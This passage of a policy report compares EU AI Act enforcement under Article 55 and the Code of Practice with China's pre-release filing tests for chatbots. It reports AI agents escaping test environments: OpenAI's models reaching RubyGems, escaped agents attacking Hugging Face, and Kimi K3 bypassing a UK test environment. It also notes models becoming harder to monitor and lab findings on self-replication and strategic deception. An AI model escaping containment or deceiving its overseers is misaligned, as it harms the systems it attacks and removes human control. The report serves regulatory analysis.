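The Commission may designate a model below the threshold after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

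Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
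4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't explain how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that a developer must always examine:

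- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any that its model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than they look.

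Suppose a company decides that a model may not complete more than 50% of a set of simulated attacks on office networks, and its new model completes 42%. If the company adds a margin of 10 percentage points for tricks its testers may have missed, the result counts as 52% and the model is over the limit. If it adds 5 points, the result counts as 47% and work can continue. The Code does not set the limit or the size of the margin.

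When a risk is unacceptable, the company may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with the problem. It can add safeguards, restrict access or take the model off the market, and must then assess the risk again. This commitment has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, so on paper Anthropic promised more here than in the policy it adopted in February 2026. Anthropic could still try to take competitors into account when it defines "acceptable".

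The AI Office should receive several kinds of report:

| Report | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| The company's safety and security framework | Within five business days of the company approving it |
| A report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable | Normally by the time of release, with updates at least every six months for the company's most capable models, subject to exceptions |
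| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Follow-up reports | At least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The five-day rule covers a serious cyberattack by a model even if nobody is hurt. SB 53's reporting duty did not extend that far in the Hugging Face case. As in California, though, the reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

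According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring this work, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, published that August, included no large Chinese developer.

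Article 55 still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate. Even signatories don't get a legal presumption of compliance from the Code, because only an official European standard can create one.

Breaking a promise in the Code isn't an offence in itself, but the company loses its easiest way of proving that it obeyed the law. The Commission must also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

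### From a request to a fine

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The duties cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". Beyond these, the Act provides for a series of steps:

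1. **Request for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for documents and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92 lets it demand access, including to source code.
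3. **Corrective measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply or to reduce a risk.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** It can also limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market.
5. **Fines.** Under Article 101's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before imposing a fine, but the wording of Article 93, as adopted in 2024, makes evaluations important. The article's general clause on ordering compliance mentions the duties in Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and on representatives in the EU, but not those in Article 55. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so an AI Office that can't test a model well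 would struggle to use this power.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

### Who can alert the AI Office

Employees and contractors of model developers can report problems anonymously, in any EU language, through a secure inbox that lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions. This group is wider than SB 53's "covered employees". Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain separately under Article 89, but they must give their names and make a reasoned case.

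Help Net Security notes that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A company attacked by an escaped agent therefore has no dedicated way to complain about the model's developer, unless the company also builds on that developer's model.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong.

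One of the requests' two subjects was safety and security, including how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other developers received no request because the AI Office was already in close contact with them.

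More than 30 companies received requests about the other subject, copyright and training data, because they hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

It is less clear how much pressure the requests put on companies. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply receives a second request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

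Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the office considered insufficient. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

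On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies questions about their escaped agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers (Soares, *Europe Says Its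 AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not announced any fine.

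### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Act exempts research and testing before release, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic an obvious defence, since these incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", centred on the point when a company puts something on sale.

The Commission has given more than one answer about when the duties apply. It told Soares that they last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but couldn't check beforehand whether the test environment was secure.

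Article 55 supports the broader reading because it expressly includes systemic risks from a model's "development". The exemption also might not protect a company testing a model it already sold. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it matters whether that model was already on the European market. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version, with reduced guardrails.

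A fine for the attack itself would also be hard to defend, because the attack took place in July, Article 101 didn't apply until 2 August, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for failures that continued after that date or for misleading answers to its questions.

Its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, doesn't fit these cases well either. The other model in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was nothing to withdraw. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can shut down one model and use another. He suggests restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

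### Can a regulator judge limits that a company sets for itself?

The case for letting developers set the limits is that they have the evidence, including training records and unreleased versions of their models, and their staff know how a test can mislead. If legislators had written test scores into the Act in 2024, it would probably still rely on tests that current models pass easily.

Three non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have objected, in an open letter to EU leaders, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. A developer could keep a model out of the systemic-risk class by reporting a falsely low figure for computation.

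The Commission could argue that a company's limit is too lenient, because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risk whatever their safety frameworks permit, whereas California can enforce a framework only as the company wrote it. The Commission can also compare the full frameworks of all the signatories to see whose limits are loosest. The public can't, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to manage systemic risk.

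The Commission would still have to persuade a court that a limit was wrong when neither the Act nor the Code specifies a right one. To do that, it needs staff who can test models and challenge a company's reasoning. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen put the AI Office's staff at more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. A later AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, gives about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says staffing is nowhere near enough.

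To close the gap, the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and sought outside contractors, including some to evaluate AI agents. It is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The AI Office needs access to a model as well as the expertise to test it. The EU took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing because of American export controls, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The official also said that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends so much on their technology.

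In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which specifies what large platforms may not do, such as favouring their own services in search results. But before acting against an AI developer, the Commission might have to establish how much risk is too much.

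## China's safety checks before public release

In China, a company must assess a chatbot and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the public. In the European Union, a developer can release a model without the Commission's permission. China's tests mainly cover the model's output, including political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial violations. The dangers in the scientists' Beijing statement, such as self-replication, appear mostly in non-binding guidance.

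### The 2023 measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination and must respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation. They are legally responsible, as content producers, for what their services generate.

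Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to go through a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this vague phrase covers most public chatbots. The article doesn't explicitly require filing before launch, but regulators ran a national campaign in 2025 that targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A company that launches before filing therefore takes a serious risk.

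The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory would therefore not have to file a model before running a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped, though laws on hacking and network security would still apply.

### What the standard tests

The measures don't explain how to assess a model. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, explained how in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, which was published in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

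Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. The company writes its own test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
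| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company then draws random samples from three question banks:

| What the test measures | Size of the bank | Sample | Pass mark |
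|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

These figures are the same as in 2024, but some now have a weaker status. Only the 90% rate is in the main requirements of the 2025 text; the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The T in the standard's number also means it is recommended, not mandatory, although its introduction states that it supports the filing process. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, considers it unclear how enforceable the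 stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. The test measures the model's raw output, and the company can add filters that catch bad answers before users see them, so the threshold is less lax than it sounds. A bigger weakness is that the company writes the questions. The standard sets how many it must ask on each subject but not how hard they must be, so a model could score 99% on an easy set even if a determined user could get unacceptable answers from it in minutes.

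The third test prevents companies from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that avoided all discussion of Chinese politics would do well on the second test but fail the third. The chatbot's answers must also avoid harming the national image.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

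Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot. The company and its results are hypothetical, but the steps follow the two documents and the CAC's notices:

1. **Training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 items from the full collection. At least 96% must be acceptable, so 160 bad items is the most that a sample of 4,000 may contain.
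2. **First tests.** Staff find 930 of 1,000 answers free of the listed risks, and software finds 940. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 harmless ones, or 8%, so it fails the third test.
3. **Retraining.** Developers train the model to answer ordinary questions about history and politics, and it now refuses only 12 harmless questions, or 4%. They repeat the other tests too, since a model that refuses less may also answer questions it shouldn't.
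4. **Report.** The company records whether it meets each provision and attaches evidence. Three people sign: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal aspects. An outside firm may do the assessment instead.
5. **Filing.** The company applies through the local branch of the regulator. If it succeeds, the CAC lists the service nationally, and the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

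The instructions for the report come from the 2024 document, since the 2025 standard omits them. Under those instructions, failing a provision doesn't automatically end the application, because the company can show that a different measure works equally well or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. The officials who read the report therefore have considerable discretion.

Besides the paperwork, officials were putting their own questions to companies' models, the Financial Times reported in July 2024. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. The filing is more like a licence than its name suggests, because a company can't safely launch until the regulator is satisfied.

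An app that only calls a model someone else has filed registers with the local regulator and doesn't need a national filing.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The notice covers only successful filings, so these numbers don't show how many models failed or companies gave up.

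### Extreme risks are still mostly guidance

The 2024 document had one paragraph on the dangers that worry the Beijing scientists. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. It gave no test for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard drops the paragraph. A company could include a question about nerve agents in its question bank under a broader heading, such as content that other laws prohibit, but the standard does not require this.

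The government's main document on these dangers is now the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework advises developers and users on countermeasures but sets no pass mark or penalty.

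Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI went further in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Its red lines, with yellow lines below them as early warnings, create three zones, each with its own response:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release.
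- **Red:** it should suspend development, release or both.

This design resembles the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has the same limitation, since no law makes a developer use it.

The laboratory tested recent models against these lines in the same month and found none in the red zone. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone. These results are too old to show the risks of late-2026 models, but they show that a Chinese institution can run such tests. The laboratory also helped to draft the 2024 filing standard, so future rules could plausibly use its methods.

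### Steps towards binding rules in 2026

In 2026, the Chinese government moved closer to regulating loss of control, but by early December it did not appear to have added any of the extreme risks to the filing tests.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January, includes an article on AI that calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety assessment. The article is too general to test a model against.

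In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It is unclear how much a developer must improve to comply.

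China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on AI agent safety, which may be its most important step. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike GB/T 45654, it would bind companies directly. Its value will depend on whether it includes tests for escape and self-replication or only requires companies to have procedures.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led set of tests that addresses more ordinary concerns, such as data leaks and false answers. China is also preparing broader safety standards that run from development to deployment, but the November news reports summarised in AiSeek's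 *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) give no timetable.

### What happened to companion chatbots

Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They prohibit content that triggers extreme emotions in minors or encourages emotional dependence that damages real relationships. Companies may not train models on sensitive conversations. They must also warn users about excessive use and step in when they detect signs of addiction.

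The largest companies acted before the deadline. ByteDance announced that Doubao, its chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, would close its feature for creating custom characters on 15 July. Alibaba planned to withdraw Qwen's human-like agents on 10 July and more agent features on 15 July, and Tencent had made a similar change to Yuanbao in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Popular characters on Chinese platforms had included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars.

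The timing is good evidence that the rules changed what companies offered, though not conclusive, because Doubao gave only "product adjustment" as its reason. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features that earned little. But three competitors are unlikely to have decided this within weeks of each other by chance.

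The rules don't ban AI companions, and ByteDance continued to offer them. Its notice directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app, as The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports. ByteDance may have removed the custom feature because a company can test a few characters of its own in advance much more easily than millions that users invent. One of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like service.

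A rule meant to protect people from unhealthy attachment can also hurt those who are already attached. Some users objected to losing characters they had talked to for a long time. Doubao let them export their conversations until 15 October, before it deleted the data.

### Known penalties

Under the 2023 measures, regulators can issue a warning, criticise a company publicly or order it to correct a problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious, and they can have foreign services blocked. The measures set no fines themselves but refer to other laws that do. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when a failure to remove prohibited content has especially serious consequences.

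Most of the known penalties are small. In June 2024, regulators in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced prohibited content and made it switch off the writing tool for 15 days. A year later, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a companion app whose characters had generated vulgar content. Penalties across the country mostly concern content or missing filings, according to Mondaq.

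Removals are much more common than formal penalties. By June 2025, platforms under the Shanghai regulator's direction had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. The figures include adverts and tutorials for unapproved products, so they don't show how many models broke the rules.

The harshest known punishment came under criminal law. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months, and they appealed. There appears to be no public record of a company being penalized for crossing one of the extreme-risk lines, which is unsurprising because those lines aren't law.

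### The case for checking first

Checking a service before release catches problems when they are easiest to correct. X restricted Grok only after the scandal over its sexualised images. A regulator that tests for obscene content before launch could find such a problem before anyone is hurt. The regulator also knows which services exist and who is responsible for each.

China's AI industry appears to have stayed active under the requirement for approval before release, although critics often warn that such requirements would freeze the industry. Companies completed more than 100 filings in September and October alone, and Chinese developers remain competitive. The burden may still fall hardest on small companies, which can't wait months for an answer and would not appear in the count of completed filings.

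For the most dangerous systems, however, China checks too late and for the wrong risks. The filing requirement applies when a company offers a service to the public, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. Chinese companies also publish many models for anyone to download, and people abroad can modify and run these without a Chinese filing. In August 2026 one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns that kind of behaviour.

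### The same machinery serves censorship

The first of the 31 risks is incitement to subvert state power, and the second includes harming the national image. Chinese officials decide what those phrases mean, so the phrases can cover ordinary criticism of the government. CSET notes that the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its tightly censored internet. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, journalists found that it wouldn't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

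The standard's keyword requirements emphasize "socialist core values" and discrimination. Companies need at least 200 banned keywords for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no such minimum for privacy or commercial violations. Some of those eight risks, such as terrorism and obscenity, would concern a regulator anywhere. Still, making a model's account of Chinese history acceptable takes time that a company could otherwise spend testing whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

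A defender can reply that the procedure does not depend on the list. Another country could keep the question banks, pass marks and filing, but replace the questions about politics with ones about weapons and fraud. The test for excessive refusals would be valuable in any country, because it penalises a company for making its model too cautious to be useful.

That reply is right about the tests but underestimates the power they give the regulator. A regulator that can block dangerous models can also block a model for telling the truth about a minister. The usual protections against this are published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to an independent court. China publishes its criteria, but the 2023 measures don't require the CAC to publish its test results or explain why a model failed. The company in Hangzhou had to guess what the regulator objected to, and a company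 in that position has a strong reason to censor more than the rules require.
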